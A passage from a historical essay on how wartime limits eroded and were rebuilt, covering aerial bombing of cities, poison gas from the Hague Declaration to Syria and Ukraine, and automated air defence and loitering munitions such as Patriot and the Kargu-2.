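|---|---|---|
| Guernica, 1937 | 300 to more than 2,000 | The Basque government counted 1,654, and Franco's regime destroyed records |
| Warsaw, September 1939 | About 20,000 to 25,000 | These figures include deaths from artillery during the siege |
| Rotterdam, May 1940 | About 800 to 1,200 | Wartime reports claimed 30,000 |
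| The Blitz, 1940–41 | About 40,000 to 43,000 | Totals depend on the dates and places included |
| Hamburg, July–August 1943 | About 34,000 to 43,000 | The fire left many bodies beyond recognition |
| Dresden, February 1945 | About 18,000 to 25,000 | Nazi propaganda claimed 200,000 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | About 80,000 to more than 100,000 | Whole neighbourhoods burned along with their records |

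Goddard and Larkin estimate that British and American bombing killed about 600,000 people in Germany as a whole, while Overy's more recent estimate is about 350,000. For Japan, Goddard and Larkin cite an official American survey's figure of 333,000 deaths, including 120,000 at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Retaliation, inaccuracy or doctrine

Historians explain the collapse in three main ways. Some stress retaliation, which fits the conditional promises of 1939 and the events of August to December 1940, but fits the American campaigns less well. The Germans had not bombed American cities, and although many Americans wanted revenge on Japan, LeMay changed tactics because the earlier raids had failed.

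A second explanation is that air forces bombed cities because they could hit nothing smaller. The British official historians leaned towards this view, and the Butt Report is the best evidence for it. *Fighting with a Conscience* (Holland, 1992) gives a similar account of the Americans, who turned to less precise methods when they met bad weather, strong defences and stubborn enemies. Holland, a US Air Force officer, adds that commanders never gave up their humanitarian principles, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the plan for Tokyo.

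But inaccuracy does not always lead an air force to bomb cities. Wrage observes that it encouraged caution in 1939, because leaders who did not want to be the first to bomb a city could not be sure their crews would avoid hitting one by mistake. Inaccuracy also explains the start of British area bombing better than its continuation. By the spring of 1944 Bomber Command could hit railway yards in France with fair accuracy, but it went on burning German cities for another year.

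The third explanation is doctrine formed before the war. Hugh Trenchard, who led the British air force in the 1920s, taught that bombing did far more damage to morale than to buildings. Holland shows that an American plan of 1917 also included German morale among its targets. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes the different choices of Britain and Germany to the cultures of their armed forces. Doctrine explains why British leaders thought of attacking morale, instead of giving up, when they learned that their bombers were missing factories. It cannot explain the firebombing of Tokyo, because such raids went against American doctrine.

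No single cause explains every step. Retaliation made it acceptable to bomb cities at all, inaccuracy discredited the alternative of attacking narrower targets, and doctrine gave Britain a reason to continue after accuracy improved. Wrage adds that Britain's fight for survival in 1940 changed the moral argument, and that the public put little pressure on the government to stop.

### How the language of precision outlived the practice

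Public pressure was weak partly because governments did not describe what they were doing. Wrage cites opinion surveys in which, as late as 1944, an overwhelming majority of the British public believed that the raids were aimed only at military targets. In 1943 Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, asked the Air Ministry to say openly that the aim was to destroy German cities and kill German workers, but the ministry refused. After Dresden, Churchill drafted a memorandum describing the raids as terror bombing carried out "under other pretexts", then replaced it with a milder version when his air chiefs objected.

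Conway-Lanz (2014), in *The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II*, finds the same pattern among American leaders. In 1938 the Senate condemned the "inhuman bombing of civilian populations". After Dresden, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, said that the policy against terror bombing had not changed. When reporters asked about Tokyo, an air force general, Lauris Norstad, similarly denied any change in the policy of "pin-point" bombing. President Truman called Hiroshima "a Japanese Army base". Officials stretched the term "military target" until it covered most of a city, but they almost never claimed that civilians were legitimate targets.

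In the Korean War, limits on bombing eroded within months. In the summer of 1950 Washington limited air attacks in North Korea to "purely military targets", and General Douglas MacArthur turned down a proposal to burn five industrial cities. On 3 November, as evidence of a large Chinese force mounted, he refused to burn the border city of Sinuiju, then approved it by evening. Two days later, according to his air commander's diary, every "installation, facility, and village in North Korea" became a military target. Press releases described the targets as "supply centers" and "buildings", though they were often whole towns. By the end of the war, bombing had at least half destroyed 18 of North Korea's 22 major cities.

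Conway-Lanz concludes that the norm survived as a value but gave civilians very little protection. It is harder to know whether officials believed their own words. Conway-Lanz found no evidence that the commanders in Korea, even in private, spoke of wanting to kill civilians, and thinks that Americans increasingly judged bombing by its intention, so that they saw unintended deaths as a tragedy instead of a crime. The official language hid the change from the people who might have objected, but it also left a principle that later governments could write into law.

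### The recovery of civilian protection after 1945

The limit on bombing civilians recovered slowly at first. The war crimes trials punished German and Japanese leaders for atrocities against civilians, but Conway-Lanz notes that no tribunal prosecuted anyone for indiscriminate bombing. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 contained almost nothing about such bombing because the United States and Britain opposed restrictions. In 1968 the UN General Assembly affirmed a ban on attacking civilian populations as such.

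Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, finally made the ban explicit by prohibiting attacks on civilians and threats or violence meant mainly to terrorise them. It also addresses the ways the earlier limit had failed. An air force may not treat separate military targets in a city as one large target, which rules out area bombing. It may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It also may not attack civilians in reprisal, so one side's breach no longer releases the other. The treaty has more than 170 parties, but the United States has never ratified it, and Britain reserved a limited right to reprisals when it joined.

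Practice changed too, especially once laser and satellite guidance let aircraft hit single buildings. Wrage finds that the United States observed the limit with few exceptions in the 1990s and early 2000s, because principle, technology and political interest again favoured it. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, military lawyers reviewed each proposed target. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in that campaign, fewer than many single raids killed in the Second World War.

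It is uncertain how deep the recovery goes. Conway-Lanz warns that Americans may have become "only more fortunate" and not more virtuous, and notes that the United States has not fought an evenly matched war since Korea, so nobody knows whether its definition of a military target would hold under the pressure of another one.

Goddard and Larkin criticise the idea of precision itself. They argue that the American air force came to judge attacks by whether it had followed a precise procedure rather than by whether civilians died. An attack can follow the procedure and still kill many people. They cite an American major's description of the battle of Mosul in 2016–17, where fighters moved from building to building and precision strikes followed them, destroying one building after another. Accurate weapons can also make commanders more willing to bomb crowded areas. The gains since 1945 are still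 very large, but these problems make careful targeting procedures weak evidence of how many civilians an air force is sparing.

### The five signs

| Sign | 1939 to 1945 | Since 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| How often actors breached the limit | At first mainly Germany in Poland, then most major air forces | Less often among Western air forces; Russia and Syria have bombed cities heavily |
| How they justified it | As retaliation, or by calling cities military targets | By denying it, or calling the deaths unintended |
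| Whether others objected | Loudly in 1937–39, then only a few clergy, writers and politicians | Governments, UN bodies and human rights groups regularly protest |
| What written rules required | No binding treaty specifically on bombing from the air | An explicit ban on attacking civilians |
| What a breach cost | No prosecutions for bombing cities | Usually condemnation, sometimes sanctions or arrest warrants |

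*To Bomb or Not To Bomb* (Baker, 2023), an undergraduate thesis, rates the norm's strength across the last century. It finds that outside enforcement best explains why the norm grew stronger or weaker, and that the most powerful state has often weakened it. The war years fit the enforcement explanation, since by 1942 every country strong enough to punish the bombing of cities was itself at war. But Baker's scale measures treaties, official reports and criticism of violations, so it works poorly when governments keep endorsing a limit and redefine their targets in secret, as Britain did in 1942.

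## Poison gas: a limit that fell and was rebuilt

The limit on gas was older than the weapon, whereas the limits on submarines and bombing broke down under weapons that armies already had. History News Network's *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?* notes that people have thought of poison as a treacherous way to kill since ancient times. In 1899, before any army had useful gas shells, governments meeting in The Hague promised in the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was "the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

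This promise left several gaps. It covered projectiles, but not gas that soldiers released from a container on the ground. The words "sole object" left room for a shell that spread gas and also scattered metal. A lawyer could argue that a gas that only stung the eyes was neither asphyxiating nor deleterious (harmful). The promise applied only between governments that had joined, and it lapsed if an outsider entered the war. Britain joined in August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, 1907), but the United States never did. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, saw no point in banning gas when navies could sink a ship at night and leave hundreds of sailors to drown.

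Another Hague rule banned "poison or poisoned weapons" without these gaps. Before the war, however, most legal scholars who discussed it had poisoned wells and food in mind, and hardly any asked whether it covered gas.

### From tear gas to chlorine

Shortly before the First World War, French police looked for irritants that could drive armed gangs out of buildings without a shoot-out, according to Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020). In August 1914 the French army began firing tear-gas grenades from rifles. Officers could think of the grenades as police equipment. French instructions of February 1915 told soldiers that the vapours were "not deadly, at least when small quantities are used", and advised them to attack a trench while the gas still hung over it.

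Germany moved from grenades to artillery shells. In October 1914 its gunners fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that combined an irritant powder with shrapnel, so that gas was not their only purpose. On 31 January 1915 they fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians near Bolimów, in Poland, but the weather was too cold for the chemical to work. HistoryNet explains that Germany could regard both substances as allowed because they did no lasting harm. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* reports that after both attacks failed, the Germans looked for a better way to deliver gas.

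The chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it to the enemy. Jones (2015) writes in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that two senior commanders objected on moral and military grounds, but the chief of the general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, decided to try it at Ypres in Belgium. The Germans believed that the Allies lacked the chemical industry to respond, though Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a German army commander, was less sure, because the wind at Ypres usually blew towards the German lines. On 22 April 1915 German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders, and about 150 tonnes of chlorine drifted over French and Algerian soldiers, who choked or ran.

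Because chlorine kills, Germany could no longer argue that its gas was harmless, but it could argue that a cylinder is not a projectile. In Hansard (1915), a member of Parliament asked whether any treaty forbids gas that does not come from a projectile. The minister conceded that the wording covered only projectiles, but answered that the ban was "obviously" aimed at the gas and not at the means of spreading it. According to a German defence of the attack, printed in the Evening Post's *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915), the governments at The Hague had instead wanted to stop gas shells from falling on people who had no chance to escape, and a drifting cloud was no worse than the floodwater that Germany's enemies had used in Flanders.

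The official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915) also argued that France had used gas first. It reprinted the French instructions and treated the phrase about small quantities as an admission that larger quantities would kill. This defence is hard to reconcile with the claim about cylinders, since a government that thought its gas cloud was lawful would not have needed a French precedent to excuse it.

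Nobody knows how much such arguments influenced the decision. Haber later said that Falkenhayn had checked the law himself and was certain that the orders were legal. The historian Isabel Hull found no documents that explain the decision, and the known legal defences date from after the attack. The gap in the wording may have been more an excuse than a cause, but it helped to blur the violation, and foreign governments reacted weakly. British politicians and generals were outraged, but historians have found no official protest from any neutral country. The United States, which was soon demanding that Germany stop its submarine attacks on merchant ships, made no protest about gas.

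### From Loos to mustard gas

The British commander in France, Sir John French, denounced the attack as a breach of the Hague agreement, then asked London for gas of his own to "turn their own weapon against them". The cabinet needed several meetings to agree. It reasoned that Germany had broken the rule and Britain was only replying. On 25 September 1915, at Loos, British troops released about as much chlorine as the Germans had at Ypres. The air was almost still, and some of the gas hung over their own trenches. In three days it injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed seven. Within five months, British commanders had gone from calling gas an atrocity to depending on it. General Douglas Haig had insisted before Loos that the attack should not go ahead without gas.

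Masks soon gave good protection against chlorine, so both sides looked for something stronger. On 19 December 1915 Germany released the deadlier gas phosgene near Ypres. This too seemed a small change, because soldiers still released the gas from cylinders. In February 1916 the French put phosgene into artillery shells with just enough explosive to burst them. These shells broke the 1899 declaration even on the narrowest reading, since they had no real purpose except to spread gas. But both sides had been using lethal gas for months, and shells only made it more accurate and less dependent on the wind. Germany replied with its own lethal shells in March.

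In the summer of 1917, again at Ypres, Germany introduced mustard gas, which blisters the skin and can stay on the ground for days, so a mask is not enough. For the gunners, it was another filling for a kind of shell they already fired. By the end of the war, gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition, a third of French, a quarter of British and a fifth of American. A common estimate is that gas killed about 90,000 soldiers, but historians dispute the figures for Russia, which probably lost the most.

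In February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to all sides to stop using gas. By then gas was so routine that the appeal "badly backfired", according to Arms Control Law. The Allies answered that they were using gas in reprisal. Both sides still justified gas as a response to someone else's breach, which implied that the rule existed even though no major army obeyed it.

### The Geneva Protocol and its early breaches

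After the war, lawyers in Germany and the Allied countries argued bitterly about who had broken the law, but their governments agreed that gas should be illegal in future. The Washington treaty of 1922 would have banned it, but the treaty failed because of a disagreement over submarines. Governments tried again in Geneva in 1925, at a conference on the arms trade. According to the notes to the *Geneva Protocol* (1925), the United States wanted to prohibit exports of poison gas. France suggested banning its use, and Poland had bacteriological weapons added.

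The ban in the *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925) covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". It drops the words "projectiles" and "sole object", so it applies however an army delivers the gas and whatever else the weapon does. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, notes that the protocol barely fills a page and had 146 parties a century later.

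The Protocol did not limit the production or storage of gas. Britain and several other countries reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so in practice they had agreed only not to use it first. The United States and Japan signed the Protocol but did not ratify it before the Second World War.

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol but broke it within eight years of its taking effect. From December 1935, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Italy at first hid or denied this, and later presented it as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions for the invasion, but it left out oil, added no penalty for the gas, and lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won. Japan used gas in China from 1937, starting with irritants and moving on to mustard gas, much as European armies had done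 in the First World War. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

### Why armies in Europe did not use gas from 1939 to 1945

In 1939 there was little reason to trust the ban, and the British government had handed out tens of millions of gas masks to civilians. Yet the armies fighting in Europe did not use gas against each other on any significant scale, despite having large stocks of it. This restraint applied only to the battlefield. Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps.

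Fear of retaliation explains much of this. President Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that the United States would use gas only if its enemies did so first, and the Allies kept supplies near the front to back up the threat. An American ship was secretly carrying mustard gas when German bombers hit it at Bari, Italy, in December 1943, and the gas killed more than 80 servicemen. Germany had invented nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but Hitler's advisers wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China also fit this explanation, because neither country had to fear retaliation there.

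Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for restraint in the Pacific in 1945, when Japan could do little to strike back. That May the American army chief, George Marshall, suggested using gas against Japanese troops who refused to surrender, and argued that it was no less humane than flamethrowers. The United States burned Japan's cities that year but did not use gas.

Many officers disliked the weapon. It depended on the weather, slowed armies that wanted to move quickly, and forced the troops using it to wear masks. James Edmonds, the British official historian, wrote in 1947 that gas had "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". Jeffrey Legro, who attributed the bombing of cities to the cultures of the armed forces, thinks culture also explains why armies neglected gas, since they had built their plans around other ways of fighting. But officers had disliked gas in 1915 too, and all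 the main armies still planned to fire more of it in 1919.

The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that gas carried a special stigma. Treaties had singled it out since 1899, so using it became a political decision for heads of government, while commanders could adopt other terrible weapons with much less debate. In his view, the stigma also discouraged armies from preparing for gas warfare, so some of the practical objections to gas resulted from the taboo. Winston Churchill is a difficult case for Price because in July 1944 he asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would help Britain, and dismissed the moral objections. The chiefs advised against it, mainly because they doubted it would be decisive and expected Germany to respond.

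The economist Thomas Schelling offered another explanation in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Enemies at war can rarely negotiate limits, so each side has to guess which limit the other will recognise. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only from certain weapons. Each of these rules would have raised questions about how much gas, where and in what circumstances, and a wrong guess could have ended all restraint. "No gas" raised none of these questions, so both sides could settle on it without negotiating. Schelling's argument also helps explain the failure of 1915. The Hague Declaration allowed some gas, depending on the container and its other effects, so each army could find a new weapon that the rule allowed or nearly allowed.

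A bright line is a limit so simple that everyone can see when it has been crossed, but that visibility alone does not stop states from crossing it. Italy used gas when it expected no serious punishment. Schelling's account best explains where the line lay, and fear of retaliation best explains why Germany and the Allies did not cross it. American restraint in 1945 is the strongest evidence for Price's taboo, since fear of Japanese retaliation can hardly explain it.

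### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

The worst breach after 1945 came in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Iraq used tear gas in 1982, then mustard gas, then nerve agents, and in March 1988 its aircraft gassed the town of Halabja, killing several thousand Kurdish civilians. UN investigators had confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian soldiers, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions over the attacks.

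The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, closed most of the remaining gaps. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, which ends the right to retaliate with them. They must also destroy their stocks and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but still allows police to use it. The OPCW has 193 member states. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles.

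Syria resumed using chemical weapons soon after it joined the Convention. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people, perhaps as many as 1,400, in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Obama had called chemical weapons a red line. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. From 2014 its helicopters dropped chlorine, which it could keep because industry uses it, and in 2017 its air force used sarin again. Arms Control Law calls it "painfully paradoxical" that the destruction of deadlier agents brought back chlorine, the gas used in 1915.

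Other states punished Syria for these attacks, but late. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. That year OPCW members also gave the organisation the power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The attacks went on for years, but the response left the rules on enforcement stronger than before.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

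Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns tear gas, which also began the escalation in 1914. *Chemical weapons watchdog finds prohibited CS tear gas use against Ukraine forces* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) reports that Ukraine's general staff had counted 626 Russian attacks with toxic munitions by early 2024. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026) puts Ukraine's count at more than 14,000 by November 2026. It also cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. French soldiers were advised to use tear gas in a similar way in 1915.

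The counts come from one side in the war, but outside laboratories have confirmed a few of the cases. OPCW (2024) reports that two laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade shell and trench soil from an incident near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. The Moscow Times (2025) notes that this was the first confirmation of riot-control gas in an area of active fighting in Ukraine. OPCW (2025) confirmed CS in samples from three more incidents in October 2024.

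The OPCW did not identify who had used the gas. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the Illinka attack, which concluded that a drone had dropped a Russian-made grenade on a border guards' post. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the investigation as the first to link CS gas to the Russian military. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) explains that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence consistent with OPCW standards, but this is not a finding of guilt. Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, whom they suspect of ordering at least seven such attacks.

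Russia denies using banned munitions. Its envoy claimed that the Ukrainian report relies on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The United States and Britain have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a more toxic gas from the First World War, and Russia has accused Ukraine of using it in January and April 2026 (Aleshin, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*).

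Some Russians have been more open than their government about using gas. University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* cites a battalion commander who claimed in May 2023 to have dropped gas grenades on Ukrainian soldiers, and a Kremlin-backed news channel reported similar attacks that month. An officer who says this publicly probably doesn't see tear gas as a serious violation. The American position may have encouraged that view, because the United States still reserves the right to use irritants for some military purposes, which Arms Control Law describes as a breach of the Convention.

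Governments have objected firmly to Russia's conduct, but with limited effect. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical weapons, but most OPCW members did not join the statement. The United States and Britain have imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, lists further steps governments could take, but notes that an inspection at the front would need a ceasefire and political support from both sides. It also asks whether the OPCW can stay credible if no action follows its findings.

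### The five signs

| Sign | 1914 to 1918 | Since 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| How often actors breached the limit | Routinely, by all the main armies | Rarely for long periods, but repeatedly in a few wars |
| How they justified it | As within the wording, or as a reprisal | Mostly by denying it |
| Whether others objected | Enemies did, but neutral governments hardly at all | Weakly over Iraq, more strongly over Syria and Ukraine |
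| What written rules required | A narrow ban on gas shells | A ban on use, and later on possession |
| What a breach cost | Gas attacks in return | Often little, but air strikes and lost voting rights for Syria |

Later breaches have weakened the norm against irritants such as tear gas more than the norm against lethal gas. If Ukraine's figures are even roughly right, parts of the Russian army now use tear gas routinely, and their soldiers have faced almost no consequences. This erosion in one army, for one type of gas, does not meet Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test for the norm as a whole, because governments still call these attacks violations and Russia denies them instead of claiming a right to use gas. It is still dangerous because lethal gas followed the use of irritants in 1914, in China and in Iraq.

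The history of gas also shows that erosion can be reversed, even after every major army has abandoned a limit. Governments wrote the simpler rule only after gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers. The new rule did not protect Ethiopia or China, and governments took another seven decades to add inspections and a ban on stockpiles. By contrast, they later banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely.

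## Weapons that pick targets themselves, from ship defences to Ukraine

By about 1980, navies had guns that could pick their own targets, more than thirty years before diplomats began to discuss human control over attacks. So no written rule marks the starting point, unlike with gas shells, which governments restricted before any army had useful ones. The nearest thing to an original limit is the older practice in which a gunner, pilot or officer identified each target before anyone fired at it.

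That practice weakened first in air defence, because supersonic aircraft and better missiles left crews too little time. In the Second World War, anti-aircraft gunners still tracked enemy planes by hand, even when the gunsight calculated how far ahead to aim. After Egyptian boats sank an Israeli destroyer with low-flying missiles in 1967, navies realised that their crews might not react fast enough to stop such an attack.

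### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot divide the work

The United States responded with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence. Its crew chooses the operating mode and sets limits on what the gun may attack. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile by itself, and the crew can only stop the gun. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that more than twenty countries had bought Phalanx by 2017, and 89 had air defence systems of some kind.

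Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and its current radar can reportedly track more than a hundred objects at once. In 1988, Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew had to do so themselves. On 3 July that year, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and only four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

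The captain heard that the aircraft was descending, although the system showed it climbing. One likely reason is that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American plane landing elsewhere. A nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew made the decision, but they based it partly on information that Aegis had presented unclearly.

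Patriot, a land-based missile system, needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts how the automatic mode became normal. Patriot's engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have operated only in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft also use.

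Early studies found that Patriot's software handled unusual situations badly. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic. According to official statistics, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the share below 9 percent.

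Soldiers described near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came home confident. It kept using automatic mode, cut its crews' training and gave the job to less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers and urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, but "got nowhere". Within a decade, a mode that the Army had ruled out had become routine, mainly because it seemed to work in one emergency.

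### The Patriot deaths of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base. Both crew members died. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found many causes. The software's definition of such a missile was very broad, because its programmers had based it on weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification signal had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a backup signal, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture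 of the air traffic around them. (The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous", but it means this isolation from headquarters, not a machine acting alone.)

A person did decide to fire, and had about a minute to do so. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

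Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the effect of a command to fire. The Patriot missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and instead hit an American F-18, killing its pilot, the third airman to die. Nobody had chosen to attack an aircraft, and the officer had either forgotten the batteries' mode or never known it.

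The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and almost certainly stopped them all. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board concluded that operating Patriot in a "largely automatic" way would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war, and it called for more human control.

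The armed forces did tighten the limit. After the second shooting, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units still needed its approval in 2017. The Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. The recovery was incomplete, however. Hawley reports that training did not become much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

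Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for missile defences to use lethal force, but it has never defined that phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met even if that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

### Whether practice has set a low standard

Bode, Watts and the political scientist Hendrik Huelss think such systems had effects beyond air defence. Bode and Huelss's *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (2021) distinguishes practices that people openly debate, such as treaty negotiations, from habits that form as armed forces design, test and operate weapons. Nobody has to defend these habits in public, yet they make it harder for diplomats to agree on a more demanding standard later.

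To test the idea, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems operated by at least sixty countries and studied several accidents in detail. They found that successive upgrades had generally turned operators from active controllers into supervisors. In their view, operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation around them, and have the time and ability to question the computer's output. The crews in the accidents usually lacked at least one of these. In January 2020, for example, an Iranian crew that had been told to expect cruise missiles could not reach its superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret its radar. It shot down a Ukrainian airliner with 176 people aboard. Iran blamed human error. Bode and Watts argue that this explanation draws attention away from how the system shaped the decision.

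Their best evidence that expectations have fallen comes from a group that wants strict rules. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". If having a few seconds to stop a machine counts as meaningful control, the standard excludes much less than its name suggests.

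The campaign had reasons for accepting these systems, however. They mostly shoot at missiles and rockets, work within narrow settings and allow a person to override them. Accepting them for those reasons does not commit anyone to accepting a drone that targets soldiers. The research also relies on accidents, which attract investigators, so it will contain few of the occasions when supervision worked. Its claim about an unstated norm is also hard to disprove. The Patriot record firmly supports a narrower claim, that an army can gradually stop following its own written cautions without deciding to lower its standards. It does not show that the makers of armed drones later took Patriot as their model.

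### Loitering munitions and the Libya report

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then crashes into the target and explodes. Early types such as the Israeli Harpy searched for radars, which can be identified by the signals they emit. People and ordinary vehicles are much harder to identify. In 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly used a related Israeli drone, the Harop, against a bus carrying Armenian volunteers, killing seven people. The Harop can attack autonomously, but that does not mean it did so in this case. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that armies usually have a person approve a loitering munition's attack, but that some of these weapons appear able to attack without that approval.

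The best-known claim that a drone had attacked people by itself came from Libya. In 2020 forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar were retreating from troops of the internationally recognised government, which Turkey supported. A panel of experts working for the UN Security Council reported in March 2021 that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters (quoted in KPBS, 2021). The panel said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

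The wording is weaker than many headlines suggested. The word "or" leaves open which weapon made any given attack, and "remotely engaged" could describe a drone under a person's control. The sentence about programming describes how the weapons were set up, but does not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target. The panel also did not say whether the drone had killed anyone.

Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) reports that Turkish military sources confirmed the use of Kargu-2s in Libya on several occasions. They said the drones flew to the area on their own, but operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. Both had an interest in saying so, but their denials still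 matter because they show that in 2021 a company selling an advanced weapon did not want credit for an autonomous attack.

Little followed. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) records that a Security Council committee considered the report on 5 March, but most of the press noticed the passage only at the end of May. *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters, U.N. Says* reports that the UN declined to comment. That December, the countries discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. They had little to act on, since the attack was unproven, the war was confusing, and the passage was a few sentences in a long report about sanctions.

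### Ukraine and Russia, from pilots to software

Small drones became one of the main weapons in the war in Ukraine. At first, people controlled them almost entirely. Both sides used commercial quadcopters to find targets and drop grenades, and from 2023 they relied increasingly on first-person-view drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. These drones were cheap and accurate, and Ukraine was short of artillery shells. Its defence ministry bought about 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025.

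Each pilot needed a radio link to the drone, and both armies learned to jam it. Even without jamming, the video often broke up in the last seconds, when the drone dropped behind trees or a hill. Researchers at RUSI, the British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. They also credited small drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine was damaging or destroying, so each improvement in the success rate mattered a great deal.

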